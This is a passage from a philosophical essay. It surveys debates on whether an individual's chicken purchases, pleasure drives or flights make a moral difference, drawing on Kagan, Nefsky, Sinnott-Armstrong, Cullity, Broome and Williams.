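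McMullen and Halteman expect the figure for chicken to be close to one in the long run. Most growers absorb the loss when prices fall, but some who are barely covering their costs lose their contracts or leave the business. Prices then return to roughly the cost of producing a chicken, so bargain hunters no longer have a reason to buy more. This reasoning is standard economics, but McMullen and Halteman concede that long-run responses are hard to measure and that they have no accurate studies of the particular industries. The estimate of 0.76 is based on more data.

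Some critics doubt that anyone can trace the effects of a purchase through an interconnected economy. Ted Warfield points out that when people pay a phone bill, some of the money goes to telephone workers who buy chicken. McMullen and Halteman calculate that $100 spent on a phone bill leads to about 1.6 cents of extra spending on meat and eggs, or $3.45 under the least favourable estimates they could find. The shopper therefore has a much stronger reason to give up chicken than his telephone.

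Sometimes, if one person refuses to do something, others will do all of it instead. Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, uses Bernard Williams's example of George, a chemist who disapproves of chemical weapons and is offered a job developing them. If George refuses, another chemist will do the same work. Calculating expected effects gives George no reason to refuse, because his refusal does not make the research any less likely. The last column of the table shows how much of a food others will consume instead when one shopper gives it up. The fraction is small for eggs but almost half for milk.

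### From a million purchases to one

The estimates describe the effects of market-wide changes in demand, so Budolfson can accept them and still deny that one buyer's expected effect equals the average effect of many. Isaacs and colleagues (2024) give two arguments that the expected effect is usually close to the average.

Suppose Americans bought a million extra chickens in one week, in shops across the country. If farms raise 0.76 more birds for each extra one bought, they would raise about 760,000 more. The effects of the purchases, taken one after another, must add up to that total, so they cannot all be close to zero. The first purchase could have almost no effect if later ones had much more. But a million purchases amount to fewer than three extra chickens per supermarket, and it would be strange if the effect of a purchase in one town depended heavily on two more sales at the same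 counter or on what people were buying a thousand miles away.

The other argument works even if the industry responds in big, irregular jumps. Suppose the shopper is 95 per cent confident that Americans will eat between 9.58 and 9.62 billion chickens in a given year. One more purchase may have no effect at some totals in that range and an enormous effect at others, but he cannot tell which applies, so he has to average over them all. Isaacs and colleagues calculate that the expected effect of one purchase is then at least 0.68 of a chicken. They warn against taking the exact figure literally, but claim that it is not hundreds or thousands of times smaller than one.

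They also argue against the idea that a single sale is bound to get lost between the shop and the farm. If shops sent their orders by carrier pigeon and one pigeon in ten arrived, and wholesalers wrote theirs in the sky and farmers read one in ten, only one order in a hundred would get through. A million extra purchases would then lead to only about 10,000 extra farmed birds, but the evidence is that they lead to far more.

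None of this applies to Richard's T-shirts, because his customers know that he is thousands of sales away from changing his plans. A supermarket employee who knows her shop's sales and ordering rules may be in a similar position with chicken. But a buyer has to know a lot before the expected effect of her purchase falls to zero. Andrew Chignell imagines a chain that has sold between 19.9 and 20 million chicken sandwiches every month for ten years, and that orders a million chickens a month as long as sales stay in that range. Isaacs and colleagues calculate that buying one chicken's worth of these sandwiches still has an expected effect of more than 0.08 of a chicken.

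Norcross argued in 2020 that the attacks on the original calculations had failed, but *Ethical Veganism and Free Riding* calls attempts to show that individual vegans have an effect "unsuccessful or at best inconclusive". The sceptics now seem to have the harder task, because they need a mechanism that reduces the effect of one purchase without equally reducing the effect of a million scattered purchases, and ordinary waste does not do that.

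### Harms too small to notice

Kagan's reply requires some purchase to make a difference that matters, but some harms seem to build up without any single act making such a difference. In 1975 the philosopher Jonathan Glover imagined a hundred armed bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's plate of a hundred beans and eats them all. The following week the bandits have scruples, so each takes one bean from every plate. The villagers go just as hungry, but each bandit can now say that no villager would notice what he took.

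Glover thought it absurd that the second raid could be innocent. He held that if it takes a hundred such acts to do a noticeable harm, each of them does a hundredth of it. That seems right for the beans, but dividing a result by the number of people who took part can give wrong answers in other cases. Kagan repeats an example from Derek Parfit in which five people save 25 lives, though four would have been enough. Crediting each with five lives would justify the fifth person in joining the others even if she could have gone elsewhere and saved someone who would otherwise die.

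Glover's bandits inspired Parfit's case of the harmless torturers in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In Kagan's version, a thousand people each control one switch on a machine that sends an electric current through a victim. When all the switches are on, he is in agony, but no single switch makes a difference he can feel. Parfit thought that people can do harm that nobody perceives, and that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. Kagan finds the idea of imperceptible pain hard to accept, since pain is bad because of how it feels.

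Kagan instead denies that the case is possible. Suppose we ask the victim after each switch whether he is in pain. He says no at the start and yes at the end, so his answer must change after some switch, and at that point he feels something different. The torturers are then like the butcher's customers, because each risks turning the switch that matters without knowing which one it is.

According to Venkatesh, Nefsky replies that this is a version of the sorites paradox, or paradox of the heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to turn it into something else, yet someone who keeps removing grains will end up with no heap. Most people do not conclude that one particular grain must make the difference, and philosophers disagree about what to conclude instead. Kagan's argument shows that the victim's answer must change at some point, but it is less clear that his pain changes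 there, because he might hesitate for a long time between yes and no.

This dispute matters less for chickens than it might seem, since a farm cannot raise a tenth of a bird. Nefsky herself thinks that most choices about food involve sharp thresholds, though we usually don't know where they are. Gradual harms are more relevant to conditions on the farm. Adding one bird to a shed of 20,000 reduces the floor space of each of the others by about a twenty-thousandth, and no bird is likely to notice. Emissions from driving raise the same difficulty on a larger scale.

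### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky's own solution is to reject the first step of the inefficacy objection. She adapts another case of Parfit's, in which ten thousand men are suffering from thirst in a desert. Ten thousand people each have a pint of water that they can pour into a cart, and a driver will share out the water equally among the men. One pint gives each man about a drop, too little to change how he feels. But a person who pours in her pint surely does something towards relieving the men's thirst.

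On this view, an act can help to bring about a result that would have happened anyway. It helps if acts of that kind contribute to the result and the result might still not happen, partly because too few people act that way. Pouring a pint into a cart that already holds plenty of water would not help. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, argues that people already think like this when they vote. A woman voting for Hillary Clinton may see her vote as progress towards a Clinton victory without thinking it will decide the election. In the same way, a shopper who gives up chicken helps to reduce factory farming as long as too few people might give it up.

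It is hard to explain why the buyer should care about helping in this sense. If the birds will be no better off, it is not obvious what his help is worth to them. Fanciullo's reply, *What Is the Point of Helping?*, raises this problem in its title. Nefsky can answer that people who ask this question about every pint of water will leave the men thirsty. That shows it would be good for people to think as Nefsky does, but it does not quite show that each person has a reason to pour.

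### What follows for the shopper

If the shopper gives up his weekly chicken for a year, he buys 52 fewer. The positions differ on what he can expect to achieve:

| Position | Birds spared, on average | Does the suffering give him a reason to stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Kagan's model, and McMullen and Halteman's view of the long run | About 52 | Yes |
| Norwood and Lusk's estimate, applied to one buyer | About 40 | Yes |
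| Isaacs and colleagues' illustrative minimum | About 35 | Yes |
| Budolfson | Close to none | Not because of his effect on the birds |
| Nefsky | Close to none | Yes, because he may help |

The difference between 35 and 52 hardly matters. Isaacs and colleagues note that cutting a purchase's effect to a quarter would be like cutting a bird's time on the farm from 40 days to 10, and few people who object to 40 days would accept 10 for a roast.

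Whether sparing birds is good depends on what their lives are like. Norwood rated farm animals' lives on a scale from −10 to 10 and gave chickens raised for meat a 3, meaning he thought their lives worth living. If he is right, the shopper who gives up chicken prevents 35 or more mildly good lives. Tomasik doubts the rating, partly because a month and a half of mild contentment may not make up for the slaughter at the end. Participants in the inefficacy debate assume an answer to this question, but the shopper needs to settle it first.

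Even if the lives are bad, having a reason to abstain does not by itself make abstaining obligatory. A consequentialist who compares a few dozen miserable lives with the pleasure of 52 dinners will say that the shopper must stop. *The Inefficacy Objection and New Ethical Veganism* (Schwarz 2025) suggests that defenders of veganism could make the weaker claim that being vegan is morally good but not necessarily obligatory. It might be supererogatory, a virtue, or one of several ways to fulfil a duty. Replies to the inefficacy objection may support this claim better than the traditional claim that veganism is obligatory. For example, if abstaining only helps in Nefsky's sense, it is easier to see why abstaining would be good than why continuing to buy the meat would be wrong.

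If Budolfson is right, the shopper cannot simply appeal to complicity as a reason to abstain. A purchase that makes no difference to how many birds a company raises probably makes no difference to its income either, so it is hard to see how the buyer supports the company. Lepora and Goodin's definition of complicity requires a contribution that is at least potentially causal, so it would assign him little responsibility. Woods's comparison with stolen goods holds up better, because a receiver is guilty even if the thief gains nothing from him. Budolfson also notes a disturbing result of judging purchases only by their effects. Factory farmers could make their products unobjectionable by deliberately raising and wasting so many extra animals that no customer's choice could matter.

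Nefsky imagines someone looking after an aunt's house who finds leftover factory-farmed chicken that will spoil before the aunt returns. Eating it will not lead anyone to raise another bird, but many vegetarians would still refuse, perhaps because eating it would express acceptance of how the bird lived. Nefsky doubts that this concern about what eating meat expresses can answer the inefficacy objection. Ben, a hypothetical customer, cares about animals and orders chicken only because he has good grounds for believing that his order will not hurt any. His order expresses indifference to them only if their suffering already gave him a reason to choose something else.

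The shopper might also influence other people. McMullen and Halteman expect each new vegetarian to give shops and restaurants slightly more reason to offer meatless food, which makes abstaining easier for the next person. Nefsky points out that most purchases go unnoticed, and that influence could not fully justify buying ethically even for a celebrity. If Beyoncé's only reason to buy ethically were that thousands of fans would copy her, she would be leading them to do something that most of them had no reason to do. A campaigner who agrees with Budolfson would face the same problem if she asked people to give up chicken, so she would do better to ask them to support a law on how farms keep their birds.

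## Driving for pleasure: whether one person's emissions can be wrong

Even if a law would do more good than personal abstention, people can still disagree about whether they should abstain until the law arrives. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong (2005), in *It's Not My Fault*, argues that a man has no moral obligation to give up a Sunday drive in a gas-guzzling SUV, even if he is driving purely for fun. Sinnott-Armstrong accepts that the engine adds carbon dioxide to the atmosphere, where it will warm the planet for centuries, and that the warming brings floods, hunger and disease.

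The driver in the example has none of the usual excuses, such as going to work or taking a child to hospital. If even he does nothing wrong, it is hard to see which ordinary emissions could be wrong.

Sinnott-Armstrong allows that it would be morally better not to waste fuel on the drive, that people who save it deserve praise, and that habitual wasters should perhaps feel ashamed. This makes staying at home sound supererogatory (good but not required), although people do not usually feel ashamed of leaving out something optional. He also holds that the United States is obliged to limit climate change, and that its citizens are obliged to make the government act.

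### The search for a principle

Sinnott-Armstrong looks for a moral principle that would make the drive wrong, and tests each candidate against other cases. The obvious candidate is that people must not harm others. He objects that the drive is neither necessary nor sufficient for any harm, because climate change will happen even if the driver stays at home, and would not happen if he were the only person driving.

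Some acts are wrong even when they make no difference to the outcome. Suppose five people are pushing a car off a cliff with someone locked inside, and three would be enough. A sixth person who joins in surely does wrong. Sinnott-Armstrong agrees, saying that the sixth person causes harm because he intends it and is doing something unusual. Likewise, when someone strikes a match and starts a fire, we call the strike the cause and not the oxygen, which is always there. The Sunday driver intends no harm and is doing nothing unusual.

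Perhaps it is wrong to contribute to a problem even without causing it. Sinnott-Armstrong compares the driver to someone who empties a quart of water into a river in flood. There is now more water, but he thinks a problem gets worse only if more people or animals suffer, and he denies that they do. He deals with the other candidates more briefly:

| Principle | Sinnott-Armstrong's reply |
|---|---|
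| Do not act on a rule that you could not will everyone to follow (Immanuel Kant's "universal law") | The driver's rule is to have harmless fun, and everyone could follow that |
| Do not act in a way that expresses a vice | Enjoying a drive is no vice if it harms nobody |
| Do not do what would be disastrous if everyone did it | It would be disastrous if nobody had children, but any one person may choose not to |
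| Do not do what ought to be illegal | The government ought to raise fuel taxes, but nobody has to pay the extra before it does |
| Do not set a bad example | The problem is too large for one driver and his imitators to affect |
| Do not join a group whose acts together cause harm | If a noisy crowd in an airport makes people miss their flights, one more loud voice is not immoral |

The replies about universal law and vice both assume that the drive is harmless. The comparison with childlessness is also weaker than it looks, because a person who chooses not to have children can rely on other people to have them, whereas the driver knows that other people will not stay at home to make up for his drive. So the argument depends mainly on the claims that one drive does no harm and that joining a harmful group is not wrong in itself.

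### Does harm come only from the total?

In *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?*, Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong (2018) defended the same conclusion against a decade of objections. "Joyguzzling" is their word for driving a fuel-hungry car solely for pleasure. They argue that dangerous climate change is emergent, a property of a whole that its parts lack. A pool of oil is slimy although its molecules are not, and plucking one hair makes no difference to whether a man is bald. Similarly, they think, large quantities of greenhouse gas are dangerous even though the amount from one drive is not.

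The quantities are certainly very unequal. *Against Sinnott-Armstrong* (Vance, 2025) compares the exhaust from one gallon of fuel to one drop from an eye-dropper, added to a flood a metre deep covering more than 40 times the area of Vatican City.

But the claim about emergence confuses what a molecule does on its own with what it does when added to a very large number of others. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replied in *Emergence and Incremental Impact* (2020) that nobody thinks a molecule does harm on its own, and that the effect of adding it to the others is what matters. He cites research which found that it takes at least 275 water molecules to form the crystal structure of ice, so the 275th makes the difference between ice and no ice even though no single molecule is icy.

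"Bald" and "heap" are vague terms, but there is usually a clear answer to whether someone died in a flood. Cullity (2019), in *Climate harms*, argues that because deaths come in whole numbers, if extra emissions lead to any extra deaths, then some emissions must make the difference, just as some purchases of chicken do.

Vance quotes another argument from Budolfson, which applies even if climate change has thresholds. If the Sunday drive pushes the atmosphere over a tipping point, somebody else's exhaust would have done the same a fraction of a second later, so the man has barely hastened the disaster.

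This would be a good reply if the world kept emitting forever. But suppose people stop in 2080. Without the drive, the final total would be smaller by the drive's emissions, and the world would never cross a threshold that lay within that small difference. A threshold is very unlikely to lie there, but crossing one could be very bad, so the driver has to consider the drive's expected effects.

### Deaths per tonne

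Cullity estimates the expected harm of one person's lifetime emissions in a rich, high-emitting country. He multiplies the harm that will ever result from the whole world's emissions during that person's life (H) by the person's share of those emissions (P):

E = H × P

To find H, he starts from estimates of 150,000 deaths from climate change in 2000 and 300,000 in 2010, a period in which he takes temperatures to have risen by about half a degree Celsius. He supposes that warming stops at 1.8 degrees above pre-industrial levels. If deaths keep rising at the same rate per degree, they reach 540,000 a year. He assumes that the effects last 1,000 years, which makes 540 million deaths. The person's share is about one two-billionth:

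540,000,000 × 1/2,000,000,000 = 0.27 deaths

By the same method, each person can expect to cause about 290 "serious effects", in which somebody needs emergency help or loses a significant part of their livelihood.

By Cullity's figures, a person emits 16 to 17 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or about 1,320 tonnes over 80 years. That gives a rate of roughly one death for every 5,000 tonnes.

In *How much harm does each of us do?*, Broome (2021) measures the harm in years of life instead. He estimates that an average American's emissions shorten other people's lives by six or seven years in total if the world responds very weakly to climate change, and by about half a year if it responds moderately strongly.

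The table applies both estimates to smaller amounts. It assumes that the drive is 60 miles at 15 miles per gallon, that a return flight between London and New York emits about one tonne per passenger, and that Broome's American and Cullity's person have the same lifetime emissions.

| | Carbon dioxide | Expected deaths, from Cullity's estimate | Life lost by others, from Broome's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
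| One Sunday drive | 36 kg | 1 in 140,000 | 7 minutes to 1½ hours |
| One long return flight | 1 tonne | 1 in 5,000 | 3 hours to nearly 2 days |
| A lifetime | 1,320 tonnes | About 1 in 4 | 6 months to 6 or 7 years |

A drive that gives one man an hour or two of pleasure may shorten other people's lives by a combined total of anywhere from a few minutes to about the length of the drive. If he drives every Sunday for 50 years, the expected harm is about a fiftieth of a death.

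These figures are very uncertain. Broome calls his own estimate very tentative. Cullity thinks his own is too low, because the early death counts left out many kinds of harm and the second degree of warming will probably do more damage than the first. But his total also includes deaths from warming that earlier generations caused, which inflates it somewhat.

The choice of 1,000 years matters most. If our descendants remove the gas from the air after a century, the same calculation gives a tenth of the harm, or 0.027 deaths for a lifetime. Cullity refuses to allow for this possibility, because someone who threatens other people cannot excuse himself by pointing out that they may avert the threat. That is a reasonable view about blame, but anyone estimating how many people are likely to die because of his driving should include the possibility.

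### What the expected harm proves

Broome argues that the weather is so unstable that one drive will change where typhoons form a few decades from now, and who catches cholera. The drive will cause some deaths and prevent others, and the driver cannot know which. The chances of good and bad results are nearly equal, but bad results are slightly more likely because more carbon dioxide means more harm on average. Broome therefore concludes in *Against Denialism* that each person's emissions are certain to do expected harm, even if they turn out to do no actual harm.

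Bakshi (2023), in *Against Broome's "Against Denialism"*, objects that this would also make it wrong to breathe more often than necessary, since every breath releases carbon dioxide and disturbs the air. The usual answer is that plants recently took that carbon out of the atmosphere, so breathing adds almost nothing overall. Bakshi thinks Broome cannot use this answer, because Broome judges acts only by their expected harm. But where the carbon came from affects the expected harm, because burning oil adds carbon to the atmosphere that had been underground for millions of years.

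Bakshi also argues that staying at home disturbs the weather too, so that on Broome's view people do wrong whether they drive or not. Both choices do change when and where typhoons occur, but neither change is worse on average, and only driving adds to the warming.

*Individual Climate Risks at the Bounds of Rationality* raises the more serious doubt of whether it makes sense to multiply a tiny fraction by an enormous harm at all. Some decision theorists think it rational to ignore sufficiently small probabilities. But if the driver may ignore 1 in 140,000 this Sunday, he may ignore it every Sunday, which adds up to a fiftieth of a death. A rule for ignoring small probabilities would have to specify whether it applies to each drive or to the whole habit.

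Cullity himself finds the argument from one person's expected harm inconclusive. Loud noise makes aggressive people slightly more likely to commit assault, but someone who adds to the noise in a street bears very little responsibility if an assault follows. He therefore thinks we have to weigh expected harm together with the degree of responsibility and the burden of acting otherwise. The driver adds a tiny amount to a threat that already exists. The people in danger know about the threat and can take some precautions. Governments could remove it, and poverty and injustice strongly affect who suffers from it.

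### A trivial pleasure

The driver also loses little by staying at home, which suggests a simpler argument. He has a moral reason, even if a weak one, not to add to climate change, and nothing of moral importance to set against it, since he could enjoy a walk or a drive in an electric car. If a person must do what the moral reasons favour when nothing important counts against it, he must not take the drive. The argument does not depend on an exact number of deaths, so someone who rejects Cullity's figures can accept it.

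Sinnott-Armstrong would reject the step from reasons to obligation. He can accept that the moral reasons favour staying at home and still deny that the man has to. The step does seem too quick as a general rule. We also have a moral reason to spend Sunday afternoon visiting lonely people in hospital, and many of us have no important reason not to. If every such reason created an obligation, very few acts would be supererogatory.

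Harm may be a special case, since we usually demand more of people when they impose risks on others than when they fail to help. Someone who scatters broken glass on a beach for fun does wrong even if injury is unlikely. But this argument counts against the drive only if the drive carries a real risk, so it still partly depends on the case for expected harm.

The same reasoning also applies to much besides driving. A person who tried to give up every pointless emission would have to remember the lights, the bath water and the disposable cups, and find out which substitutes were really better. Making all of these changes is hard, even though each one is easy. That difficulty might excuse someone who forgets to turn off a lamp, but it does little to excuse someone who decides to burn four gallons of petrol for fun.

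### Is it wrong to join in?

Some critics of Sinnott-Armstrong argue that the drive could be wrong even if it made no difference. Vance changes the story of the car on the cliff so that the people pushing it only want some light exercise, though they know that the passenger will die. A passing jogger joins in for the same reason. He does not intend harm, and the car would have gone over without him, but what he does is clearly wrong. If so, the absence of bad intentions cannot be what makes the Sunday drive permissible.

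Vance concludes from this case that it is wrong, other things being equal, to take part in a collective activity that does severe harm if one intends or foresees the harm and could stay out with little sacrifice. He applies this principle to Sinnott-Armstrong's airport case by supposing that the staff are trying to reach a courier who is carrying a kidney for a transplant, and that they have handed out leaflets explaining that noise may lead to a death. Anyone who reads the leaflet and keeps talking loudly now seems to do wrong. The original case may seem harmless only because missing a flight is a small misfortune.

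In *Don't Join the Joyride*, Skjerve and Lavik (2019) first consider the possibility that a pleasure drive is what they call a drop in the ocean, one of many acts that each do a tiny amount of real harm. If so, they argue, the drive is wrong, just as it is wrong to pinch someone's finger for no reason, even if the pain lasts only a second. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong object that this standard would require people to give up hot water and cooked food. Skjerve and Lavik answer that cooking matters enough to outweigh a very small harm and joyriding does not.

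In a case of overkill, the harm is certain whatever the person does. For example, a doctor on an aeroplane is struggling to save a man having a severe allergic reaction to nuts, and another passenger keeps eating his peanuts because the damage is done. Skjerve and Lavik leave open whether the passenger does wrong. They do not think climate change is like this, because people may still prevent much of the harm.

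That leaves emergence, in which a single act does no harm but enough such acts do. One unvaccinated child is little danger to others if nearly everyone else has had the measles vaccine, but an outbreak can follow once too many parents refuse. Skjerve and Lavik argue that acts of this kind can be wrong too. In their example, two men want to buy a pharmacist's entire stock of a nasal spray, and she has good reason to think they will make methamphetamine from it. Skjerve and Lavik think she must refuse, even though selling nasal spray is an ordinary part of her work, she wishes nobody harm, and her refusal would change nothing because the men would go to the next shop.

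Most readers will probably agree about the pharmacist, but her case differs importantly from the driver's. She would be supplying two particular men with the means to commit a crime, which is a standard case of complicity. The driver supplies nobody. He is one of many people who each burn their own fuel, and it is less clear that any of them is committing a wrong in which he could be complicit. Skjerve and Lavik also infer that *all* cases with the features they list involve obligations, since they know of no clear exceptions. But a single example can show only that such acts are sometimes wrong, not that they always are.

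### Campaigning instead of staying at home

Sinnott-Armstrong thinks environmentalists should criticise governments for failing to do their job, rather than people who drive for pleasure. In his view, people don't fulfil their duty as citizens by retiring to a simple life. He says it is better to enjoy a Sunday drive while working to make such drives illegal.

In December 1952, smoke from coal fires helped to cause a smog in London that killed an estimated 12,000 people. The Clean Air Act followed in 1956. Cullity considers what the victims could reasonably have asked of a householder with a coal fire in the years between. One answer is that he should have supported the Act, and that as long as he did so he could go on heating his house. Cullity calls this the Deflection Argument, because it turns a question about personal conduct into one about regulation. Heating a house in December matters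 more than going for a Sunday drive, so comparing the driver to the householder already favors the driver.

This argument is hard to combine with the claim that one drive makes no difference, because one vote hardly ever decides an election and one letter to a senator hardly ever changes a law. As Skjerve and Lavik point out, arguments that excuse the driver would also excuse people who stay at home on election day. An advocate of political action could reply that a vote has a small chance of an enormous effect, but anyone who counts the expected effect of a vote has to count the expected effect of a drive too. The advocate could still maintain that an hour of campaigning does more good than an hour of not driving. This may well be true, and it is a strong reason to campaign, but it does not justify driving for fun unless he has to choose between campaigning and not driving.

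Skjerve and Lavik think that personal conduct also affects what governments can do. They argue that laws against corruption achieve little where most people regard small bribes as normal, and that even modest limits on private emissions have met with protest and sabotage. They therefore distinguish two senses of obligation. A person has an "autonomous" obligation to follow a norm if there is sufficient moral reason for him to follow it, and a "heteronomous" one if his community has sufficient moral reason to enforce it through praise, criticism and shame. The harmlessness of a single drive would count only against the autonomous obligation, because a community deciding what to condemn has to consider the combined effect of all drives, which is certainly harmful.

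This would justify social pressure on people even if none of them had sufficient reason to change. A driver could fairly complain that his neighbours were blaming him for something that became wrong only when they began blaming people for it. Parking rules work in much the same way, and few people object to a fine on this ground, but a fine does not imply bad character. Sinnott-Armstrong also thinks it is usually counterproductive to condemn someone who is behaving no worse than everybody else.

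### From what "we" must do to what each must do

Sinnott-Armstrong denies that an obligation on rich countries, or on all of us together, to cut emissions automatically passes down to individuals. If the government neglects an unsafe bridge, no citizen has to repair it. Nor does anyone have to fill a single crack, even if the bridge would be safe once everyone had filled one. But citizens must press the government to repair it.

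The example is convincing when nobody else is repairing the bridge. If hundreds of neighbours are already filling cracks, and people will die if it collapses, someone with a bag of cement and a free afternoon needs a better excuse for not helping. Cullity's own view depends on this distinction. He thinks we have "participatory reasons" to join in worthwhile things that a group is actually doing, even if our own contribution makes no noticeable difference. He doesn't think these reasons apply to doing our share of something the group ought to be doing but isn't. If some friends ought to make a film together but never start, none of them has such a reason to turn up alone to film.

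Cullity argues that people are already doing something worthwhile by offsetting their emissions, which means paying for projects that reduce atmospheric carbon dioxide elsewhere. If 400,000 people offset their lifetime emissions, they can expect to prevent about 100,000 deaths. In 2019 he estimated the cost at about $500 a year for someone halfway through life who also offsets their past emissions. Nobody could justify refusing to spend $500 a year if that alone would save 100,000 lives, and Cullity thinks refusing is no easier to justify for a member of a group. If twenty people can rescue a man from a burning building, each must try as hard as a lone rescuer would have to, rather than a twentieth as hard.

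The group would spend about $8 billion, or $80,000 for each death prevented. A person who gave the same $500 to a charity that saves lives more cheaply could say that he too was taking part in something worthwhile, with better results. To explain why that person should offset instead, Cullity would have to rely more on the person's responsibility for his own emissions, which is the part of the argument Cullity found inconclusive. Cullity acknowledges that the argument also fails if the offsets do not work.

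Even if the argument succeeds, it does not show that anyone must stay at home. At the prices Cullity gives, $10 to $15 a tonne, offsetting the Sunday drive would cost about 50 cents. He leaves open whether emitting and then offsetting is as good as not emitting.

In *Climate Change and the Moral Agent* (2013), the philosopher Elizabeth Cripps distinguishes three duties that members of a harmful group might have. The first, which she calls "mimicking", is to cut one's own emissions as a fair collective scheme would require if it existed. The others are to promote collective action and to help the victims directly. Cullity suggests that voting for green candidates might fulfil the duty to promote collective action, and cites Cripps for the view that people owe more.

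Björnsson's work on groups helps to explain how duties of these kinds could arise. Activists often argue from what people could achieve together to the conclusion that each person must do something about it. Björnsson defends this reasoning against the usual objection that individuals can't have an obligation based on a result none of them can achieve alone. On his account, a group has an obligation when its members would bring about the result if they all cared about it as much as morality requires. Each member's own obligation is to care that much and to act accordingly, which may mean organising a campaign or following somebody else's lead. Someone who cared that much would find it hard to burn fuel for no good reason, whether or not they began by working out a fair share of the remaining emissions and keeping to it.

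Abstention meets the duty to cut one's own emissions, if there is one. It promotes collective action only to the extent that other people notice it, for instance by making a campaigner more credible. It does even less for the victims of climate change. Leaving an SUV in the garage on Sunday does not help a family whose house has already flooded, though the owner could send them the money saved on petrol.

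## Climate researchers who stop flying: whether campaigners must abstain

Shahzeen Attari, who studies how people use energy, was giving a talk when an audience member asked whether she had flown to the conference. The question prompted her to investigate hypocrisy, according to Grist's *People don’t trust hypocritical climate scientists, study finds*. Climate researchers often have to fly to do their work and spread their message, even though they advise other people to fly less. But a campaigner's flight, unlike a drive for pleasure, may prevent more emissions than it causes.

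### Who stopped and who kept flying

Peter Kalmus, a climate scientist in California, gave up flying in 2012 after working out that it was the largest source of his emissions. He stopped mainly because burning fuel harms people and he does not want to harm them. Kevin Anderson, a British climate scientist who stopped in 2004 and has since travelled to China by train, puts more weight on credibility. He thinks researchers undermine their call for deep cuts by flying from one conference to the next.

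In 2023 the Kiel Institute for the World Economy ordered its researcher Gianluca Grimalda back to Germany at short notice from Papua New Guinea, where he was studying how communities respond to climate change. The institute dismissed him when he refused to fly. He refused on principle and because he had promised the people he was studying that he would keep the emissions of his journey home low.

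In August 2019 the Swedish activist Greta Thunberg sailed from England to New York for a United Nations climate summit. Some of the crew who brought the yacht home had to fly out, so the voyage may have caused more flights than it avoided. The voyage makes more sense as a protest than as a way of cutting emissions. Thunberg said it showed how hard it was to travel without emissions.

Katharine Hayhoe, a climate scientist in Texas, still flies, but she gives most of her talks by video and waits until she has several invitations in one region before travelling there. Michael Mann, another climate scientist, argues that pressure on people to change their habits suits fossil-fuel companies because it draws attention away from regulation.

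### George, and living by one's convictions

George, the chemist whose refusal of weapons work would only pass the job to someone else, comes from Bernard Williams's *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). Williams gave him strong reasons to accept. His health is poor, he can find few jobs he could manage, and his family's difficulties are already affecting his small children. His probable replacement would also pursue the research with much more zeal.

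A utilitarian will say that George should obviously take the job, because it would support his family and slow the research. Williams objected mainly to how the utilitarian reaches this answer. The calculation treats George's opposition to the weapons as one more preference to add to everybody else's, although it is a conviction he has built part of his life around. Williams held that each of us is "specially responsible for what he does", and less responsible for what somebody else will do if he refuses. He thought that requiring George to drop his conviction whenever the calculation goes against it was an attack on George's integrity.

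A researcher who flies abroad to argue for a tax on flights is in the position George would be in if he took the job. She does a little of what she opposes so that there will be less of it overall. If George may refuse, then presumably she may too, even if her campaign suffers. Williams's story gives less support to the conclusion that she *must* refuse. Williams was defending George against the demand that he take the job, and George would not obviously lack integrity if he took it to slow the work down. George also objects to the work itself, while the researcher would not object to a plane that ran on clean fuel.

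Marion Hourdequin argues in *Climate, Collective Action and Individual Ethical Obligations* (2010) that individuals are obliged to cut their own emissions. She was replying to Sinnott-Armstrong and to Baylor Johnson, who thinks that people should work for a collective agreement and need not cut their emissions alone. She argues that integrity requires a person's conduct to agree with her political positions. Someone who thinks climate change is serious enough to demand new laws, but ignores it whenever she books a holiday, keeps her politics separate from her conduct. Hourdequin also draws on the Confucian idea that relationships make people who they are. If that is right, a person who cuts her emissions also affects what her friends and colleagues regard as normal.

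Whether integrity requires a campaigner to stop flying depends on what she believes. If she thinks nobody should fly until planes run on clean fuel, she acts against her belief by flying now. She can consistently fly to a treaty negotiation if she instead thinks governments should tax flights until people take only the important ones, though a weekend holiday in Ibiza would be harder to reconcile with that view. Sinnott-Armstrong is right that nobody has to pay a tax before it exists, but the campaigner's belief that some flights are not worth their emissions already applies to her own.

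Integrity can also give people a reason to act when they expect to achieve nothing. Thomas Hill argues in *Symbolic Protest and Calculated Silence* (1979) that a person may have reason to denounce a grave injustice even if speaking out will not stop it, because she can reasonably want to dissociate herself from a group that does wrong and to make clear where she stands. Thunberg's voyage fits this account well. A researcher who takes the train and tells nobody has hardly protested, though her choice may still be a form of dissociation.

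Critics reply that this is concern for one's own moral purity. If a researcher could do more for flood victims by flying, her refusal looks self-absorbed. Williams addressed this charge in a later essay, *Utilitarianism and Moral Self-Indulgence* (1976). He distinguished people who act out of concern for others from people who are really concerned with themselves as the sort of person who acts that way. Only the second group is self-indulgent, although both may do the same thing.

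This clears George of the charge if he is thinking about the people the weapons would kill, but it does not show that he is right to refuse. Suppose a parliament asks a researcher to testify in person, and her evidence would probably change the vote. She may decline to fly out of concern only for flood victims and still be making a mistake that harms them.

### Hypocrisy and the standing to criticise

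Campaigners who fly also face accusations of hypocrisy. After the release of *An Inconvenient Truth*, former US vice-president Al Gore's film about climate change, news articles attacked him for his household energy use, as Sparkman and Attari recount in *Credibility, communication, and climate change* (2020). Gore's electricity bill had no bearing on whether the planet was warming. A doctor who smokes can truthfully tell a patient that smoking causes cancer, and an argument for taxing flights is just as good when the person making it flies.

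A climate campaigner who flies often may lose the standing to criticise other people for flying. R. Jay Wallace argues in *Hypocrisy, Moral Address, and the Equal Standing of Persons* (2010) that someone who blames others for a fault and overlooks it in himself treats his own interest in escaping blame as more important than theirs. On this account, the campaigner cannot blame other passengers unless she is ready to accept the same blame. But she can demand a tax that she would pay like everybody else, because she is not asking for an exemption. She can also criticise an airline for lobbying against the tax, since she has not lobbied against it herself.

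Listeners who can't check the science may reasonably learn something from a climate researcher's behaviour. Sparkman and Attari mention experiments in which smoke enters a room and people assume nothing is urgent if nobody else reacts. An audience may likewise infer that an expert who flies every month is not very worried. This inference isn't simply an insult, but it is weak, because people do many things they know to be dangerous.

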